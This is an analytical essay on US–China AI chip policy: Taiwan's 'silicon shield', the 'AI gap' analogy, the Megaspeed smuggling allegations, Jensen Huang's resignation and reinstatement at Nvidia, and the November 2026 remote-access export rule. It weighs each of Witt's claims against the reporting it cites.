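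A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) defended the foreign factories, arguing that they make TSMC a trusted global partner instead of a single point of failure. That may be good for TSMC, but the shield depends on Taiwan being a single point of failure. The scale of Taiwan's production is a better answer to the objection. Kathrin Hille of the Financial Times thinks other countries will never make enough chips to replace Taiwan's supply, as Taiwan News reported. Cost is an obstacle too. Chang told Brookings that chips from TSMC's older American plant, in Washington state, cost about 50 per cent more than the same chips from Taiwan, and called the American drive for domestic production an "exercise in futility". But he was assuming peace, and a government preparing for war may be willing to pay the extra 50 per cent.

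TSMC's factories in Arizona gradually weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". With 30 per cent of TSMC's newest capacity on its own soil, the United States would still suffer badly from the loss of Taiwan, but it might be able to supply its armed forces and some of its AI laboratories. That would give a president one less reason to fight for the island.

Export controls weaken the deterrent that Taiwan's chip factories provide against a Chinese attack, because they reduce what China would lose if the factories were destroyed. China accounted for about 10 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2022 and North America for roughly 65 per cent, according to Fortune (2022). American rules had already stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. If China can't buy the best chips anyway, destroying the factories would hurt the United States more. Aasholm, who writes about the chip business, has asked whether China might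 benefit from destroying Taiwan's industry. American AI companies would lose their main source of new processors, while China's own chip factories, though less advanced, could continue to operate.

But China would lose more than TSMC's sales figures suggest. Its factories put Taiwanese chips into electronics sold around the world. Goldberg said in April 2025 that Huawei still depended heavily on TSMC's wafers and kept finding new ways to get them. TSMC also makes the Nvidia chips that are smuggled into China and the H200s that Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell there. By this logic, selling chips to China strengthens the shield a little, while strict controls give up some deterrence in return for a larger American lead in AI.

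Chips may also matter little in Beijing's decision whether to invade Taiwan. In 2022 Liu presented TSMC's importance to the Chinese economy as a deterrent. A year later he told the New York Times that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade nor stop it from doing so, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Chang expects restraint only if China's leader puts economic well-being first. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and a leader prepared to accept a war with the United States has presumably already accepted enormous economic losses.

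The shield is more convincing as a reason for America to defend Taiwan. Addison emphasised this in 2000, when he compared Taiwan's hardware with the Kuwaiti oil that he thought had helped bring the United States into the Gulf War. Factories in Arizona matter most to this part of the argument.

### The missile gap and the "AI gap"

In December 2025 Witt told Lichtenberg that fear of an "AI gap" with China, similar to the "missile gap" Americans once feared with the Soviet Union, was drawing Silicon Valley and the Pentagon together. Lichtenberg paraphrased him as saying that the United States was engineering a merger of the two.

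The Pentagon and technology companies have moved closer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December, Paparo and the Pentagon's research chief joined technology executives and an investor on *Deterrence by Design*, a panel at the Reagan National Defense Forum (Reagan Foundation, 2025). But "merger" is too strong a word for companies that sell mostly to civilians, and the two sides began moving closer long before the current AI boom. People on both sides saw an urgent need to repair relations in the early 2000s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

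The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead in long-range nuclear missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was lower. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

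Witt compared fears of an AI gap with China to the Cold War fear of a missile gap with the Soviet Union, but didn't say whether the AI gap was real. If "AI gap" means that America is behind, the claim is as wrong as it was about missiles. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. But Chinese AI is good and close to the lead, whereas the Soviet Union had hardly any of the feared missiles in 1960. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that performed as well as leading models using older Nvidia chips, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. Witt told WNYC Studios that DeepSeek's results seemed legitimate.

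Outsiders can also check such claims far more easily than anyone could count Soviet missiles before spy satellites, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for download. But outsiders can't see unreleased models or military applications, and they can only roughly estimate how many advanced chips China has, because some are smuggled in.

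## Megaspeed and Witt's charge that Huang knew of smuggling to China

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's restricted chips by buying smuggled ones or renting time on chips in data centres abroad. Until November 2026, smuggling was a crime and renting was usually legal. Witt has accused Huang of knowing that an executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer registered in Singapore, was running a smuggling operation. But much of the firmer evidence about Megaspeed concerns renting.

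### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers have to hide where the chips are going. The Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a ring in Texas that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company before sending the chips to China. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) says a Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

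Chinese companies do not need such a disguise to rent chips. Grunewald describes renting as generally legal so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. The headquarters condition dates from October 2023, when the United States extended its licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies operating abroad. A Singaporean company could therefore rent Nvidia's best chips to Alibaba, but a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary needed a licence to buy them.

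Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips alone make up as much as a third. The difference would put the share from remote access at at least about a seventh, but the two estimates may not cover the same chips.

Nobody can count these chips directly, so the evidence comes from reported imports, audits, court cases, people who know the traders, and estimates of how much electricity the servers would need. For example, the servers that reportedly went to Bangkok would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total, so they probably didn't all stay there. These methods miss undetected deals and can count a chip twice if it passes through several companies.

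### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed's assets rose from $75 in 2022 to $32.9 million in 2023 and $2.98 billion in 2024, according to Hong Kong press reports cited by Tatlow (2026) in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who is not related to Jensen Huang, helped found the company and led it for some months in 2023.

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Nvidia had nevertheless made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner, a decision Grunewald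 finds puzzling because it came so quickly.

In 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned Alice Huang. Singapore lacked the evidence to charge her and released her, but banned her from returning. Nvidia's top lawyer asked the Commerce Department officials on the case what was going on, and the Justice Department then took over the investigation, Grunewald writes. By late November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments were conducting a criminal investigation, according to the Associated Press. Singapore was investigating whether someone had made false declarations about server purchases, and whether servers shipped to Malaysia had gone on elsewhere.

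Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but gave no number. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". Even if it had, a cloud company earns no rent from chips in a warehouse, and it is unclear why it would keep many there.

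Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion, into China. The $4.6 billion figure is for chips that Megaspeed bought, supposedly for data centres outside China. Both figures work out at slightly more than $30,000 a chip, so the difference is in the number of chips.

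The two figures shouldn't be added together, because some of Megaspeed's chips may be in both. If Nvidia's audit was accurate, the overlap is at most the 50,000 missing chips, which would have cost about $1.7 billion. At least 190,000 of the 240,000 must then have come from other buyers, or nearly all of them if Nvidia later found nearly all the missing chips. But 136,000 is a minimum for Megaspeed's purchases, and any chips it bought beyond that could also have gone to China.

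Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. Its director Tan Yong Pong said on November 12 that the company took its duties under American export law "extremely seriously" and was ready to cooperate with US investigators, Tatlow reported.

### Huang's resignation and return

According to *Jensen Huang Returns to NVIDIA* (Handelman, 2026), the case became a scandal on October 29, 2026, when the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of spying for China. In Handelman's account, Nvidia opened an investigation on November 8, Huang resigned on November 12, and the board said five days later that it would not rehire him.

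On the evening of November 22, Trump said he hoped the board would take Huang back, and soon afterwards he called its members, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*. The board reinstated Huang the next morning. Trump told CNBC, "And I convinced them. I made the deal," as quoted by Kuo (2026) in *The Huang Man Back in Charge*. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 per cent that day.

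In a press release quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*, the board said its vote was unanimous. It said input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a committee of independent directors was still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and the president, whose own officials were advising on Huang's return, had been lobbying for it.

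The public evidence of spying is thin too. Tsai complained that the coverage was poorly sourced and that some sources had rejected the statements journalists attributed to them. He pointed out that China hawks in the government, and Huang's opponents at Anthropic and OpenAI, had their own reasons to want him gone, though he still thought there was some reason for suspicion. Tatlow, who takes Chinese espionage seriously, wrote that who or what Alice Huang is "remains unanswered". Proof that she was a spy wouldn't settle the smuggling question, since an intelligence officer might have wanted information from Jensen Huang, or influence over him, more than chips.

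Oreskovic (2026), in *LIVE*, noted that Huang's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 was his first public testimony since the reports of the affair. Three House committees were also due to question him behind closed doors that week. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied giving Alice Huang confidential information or believing that she was a spy, and said the government had never warned him about her. He was more careful about chips, saying he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

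That denial of knowledge leaves open whether the chips reached China. In May 2025 Huang had gone further, saying there was no evidence of diversion.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, pressed Jensen Huang on what he had known, according to a transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Huang said he had met Alice Huang at the end of 2023, at a dinner in South-East Asia that Nvidia gave for new cloud customers. He said he first heard of a possible link to Chinese intelligence from a recent New York Times story. Gallego then said that Alice Huang's holding company had owned Megaspeed in 2023, and that Nvidia had eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang said he had never heard of the holding company, and that any ban on sales was "not because of ownership". Ownership could matter because, if Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China,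 Nvidia would have needed licences for sales that it treated as ordinary business with a Singaporean firm.

### What Witt infers

Witt gave his view well before this testimony. He discussed the resignation with Martínez (2026) on NPR on November 12, in *Jensen Huang biographer reacts to the Nvidia CEO's resignation*, and spoke to Hoo in Singapore the next day. He told Hoo that "there is no way" Jensen Huang failed to understand that Alice Huang was "running a smuggling operation". He added that China's policy is to lead the world in AI, and that Jensen Huang would have to be "wilfully stupid" to pretend she had no connection with the government.

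Witt's reason doesn't support his accusation. China's ambitions might make it likely that a well-connected Chinese chip buyer has some official backing, but they don't show that she smuggled anything. A seller could also know that a customer was close to Beijing and still believe that its servers were in Malaysia. Huang almost certainly knew that Megaspeed served Chinese companies, but renting them computing power was generally legal.

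Chinese policy is also more complicated than Witt suggested. Beijing has steered its companies away from Nvidia since September 2025, and Tatlow reports that hundreds of thousands of semiconductors are stuck in Hong Kong, unable to enter the mainland. This weakens the inference that China's national ambition led to a state-backed smuggling operation, though less so for 2023 and 2024, when Megaspeed was expanding.

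Witt also bases his charge on Huang's character. He learned how Huang works by interviewing him and those around him, and his portrait of a demanding workaholic makes it harder to believe that Huang overlooked a multibillion-dollar customer. But Witt also found that Huang had about 60 people reporting directly to him, which leaves little time to check where any one customer's servers are. In the same interview, Witt admitted that Huang had "certainly fooled me" about his private life, which gives some reason to doubt Witt's certainty about what Huang understood.

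In Hoo's account, Witt cited no document, conversation or witness showing that Huang knew of smuggling. The case for suspicion is stronger without his argument. Megaspeed had almost no staff or history, a Chinese customer was lending it money, and it bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. These facts gave Nvidia reason to ask questions, at the latest when its auditors found 50,000 fewer chips than expected.

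Failing to ask may be enough to put Nvidia in legal trouble. American export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which investigators can infer from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts. Gallego's accusation was closer to this standard than Witt's. He told Huang he thought Huang had known "something was going on" and had wanted to keep the share price high, rather than selling the chips out of love or ideology. Gallego didn't prove this in the exchange either, but investigators could test it against Nvidia's records of what its staff noticed and whom they told.

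Witt said people close to Huang kept quiet about his marriage because they were making money and because of what Witt called a "cult of personality". People with Nvidia shares had the same financial reason to keep quiet about a suspicious customer, but Witt gave no example of anyone hiding a chip sale. A cult of personality could even help Huang's defence if it also made employees reluctant to bring him bad news.

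### Witt's forecasts

Witt thought Nvidia would have to look outside the company for its next chief executive, because everyone close to Huang was "a little bit tainted". He doubted that even Huang's most loyal lieutenants would rally behind him. He thought staff might leave for AMD or Broadcom, and that Huang might retire from public life or start another company. According to *Jensen Huang after Nvidia* (Yusof, 2026), Witt said in his festival speech that he didn't know whether Huang could still run a company or would want to, and thought Huang's motivation "might be shot".

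Ten days after the speech Huang had his old job back.

Witt had presented his forecasts largely as speculation, and he noted that Huang was still Nvidia's largest individual shareholder and could stay involved in some way. But he treated Huang's future as a matter for Huang and the company, although he had spent a year describing how close Huang was to the president. His finding that Huang had no clear second-in-command held up better than his forecasts. He was surprised that Nvidia made Colette Kress interim chief, since she had no technical background. A board without an obvious successor would have found it harder to resist Trump and the stock market. Witt doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the reinstatement by early December.

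### The rule of November 16

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a global licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement was slow to arrive. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the new rule could help the department answer its critics, who already included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Schifrin (2026), in *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, Bessent had accused Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on November 13 of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips from China.

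The Commerce Department filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their rules, and this seems to be a sign of how little trust the department had left.

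Under the rule, a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or 330 of the newer B200s reach that total. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips across them. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

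The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in those countries as the reason. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

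A company like Megaspeed would now need a licence both to buy its servers and to rent large numbers of them to Alibaba. It is also less certain now that its past rentals were lawful. The rule contains claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

### Weak controls or unworkable ones

Tatlow thinks the main lesson is that the controls were too soft. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, drew the same lesson on the day Huang resigned and called for export legislation in the year-end defence bill. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University, quoted in *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (Chan, 2026), says the case gave supporters of stricter controls "a story with a name". Yuan thinks that the controls slowed Chinese companies, but that officials concentrated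 on hardware and overlooked access to people such as Huang.

The opposite reading is that no rule can keep track of so many small, valuable objects. Huang told the Senate he had come to recognise that no company alone could stop smuggling because it was "too complex". Tsai listed as an open question whether the chips' location matters at all, or whether export controls are "sort of a polite fiction". Grunewald's figures give this view some support. He estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the licences Trump allowed, fewer than the chips missing from Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed.

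But renting shows little about whether controls can work, since the government had chosen not to forbid it. Smuggling is a better test, but the government had required little of sellers to prevent it. Nvidia announced only on November 30, with Huang due in Congress, that it would require some AI data centres abroad to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. It could presumably have required this of a customer like Megaspeed much earlier. Grunewald's estimate of almost half is also a share of China's total computing power, and the controls have kept that total small. The 240,000 chips that Alice Huang allegedly helped move over several years are far fewer than the millions Nvidia ships in a single year.

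Enforcement still depends on other governments. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that he didn't want companies to use his country to get around them. American officials need permission to enter a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand and count the servers. Under the new rule, governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and further limits on the chips they can buy.
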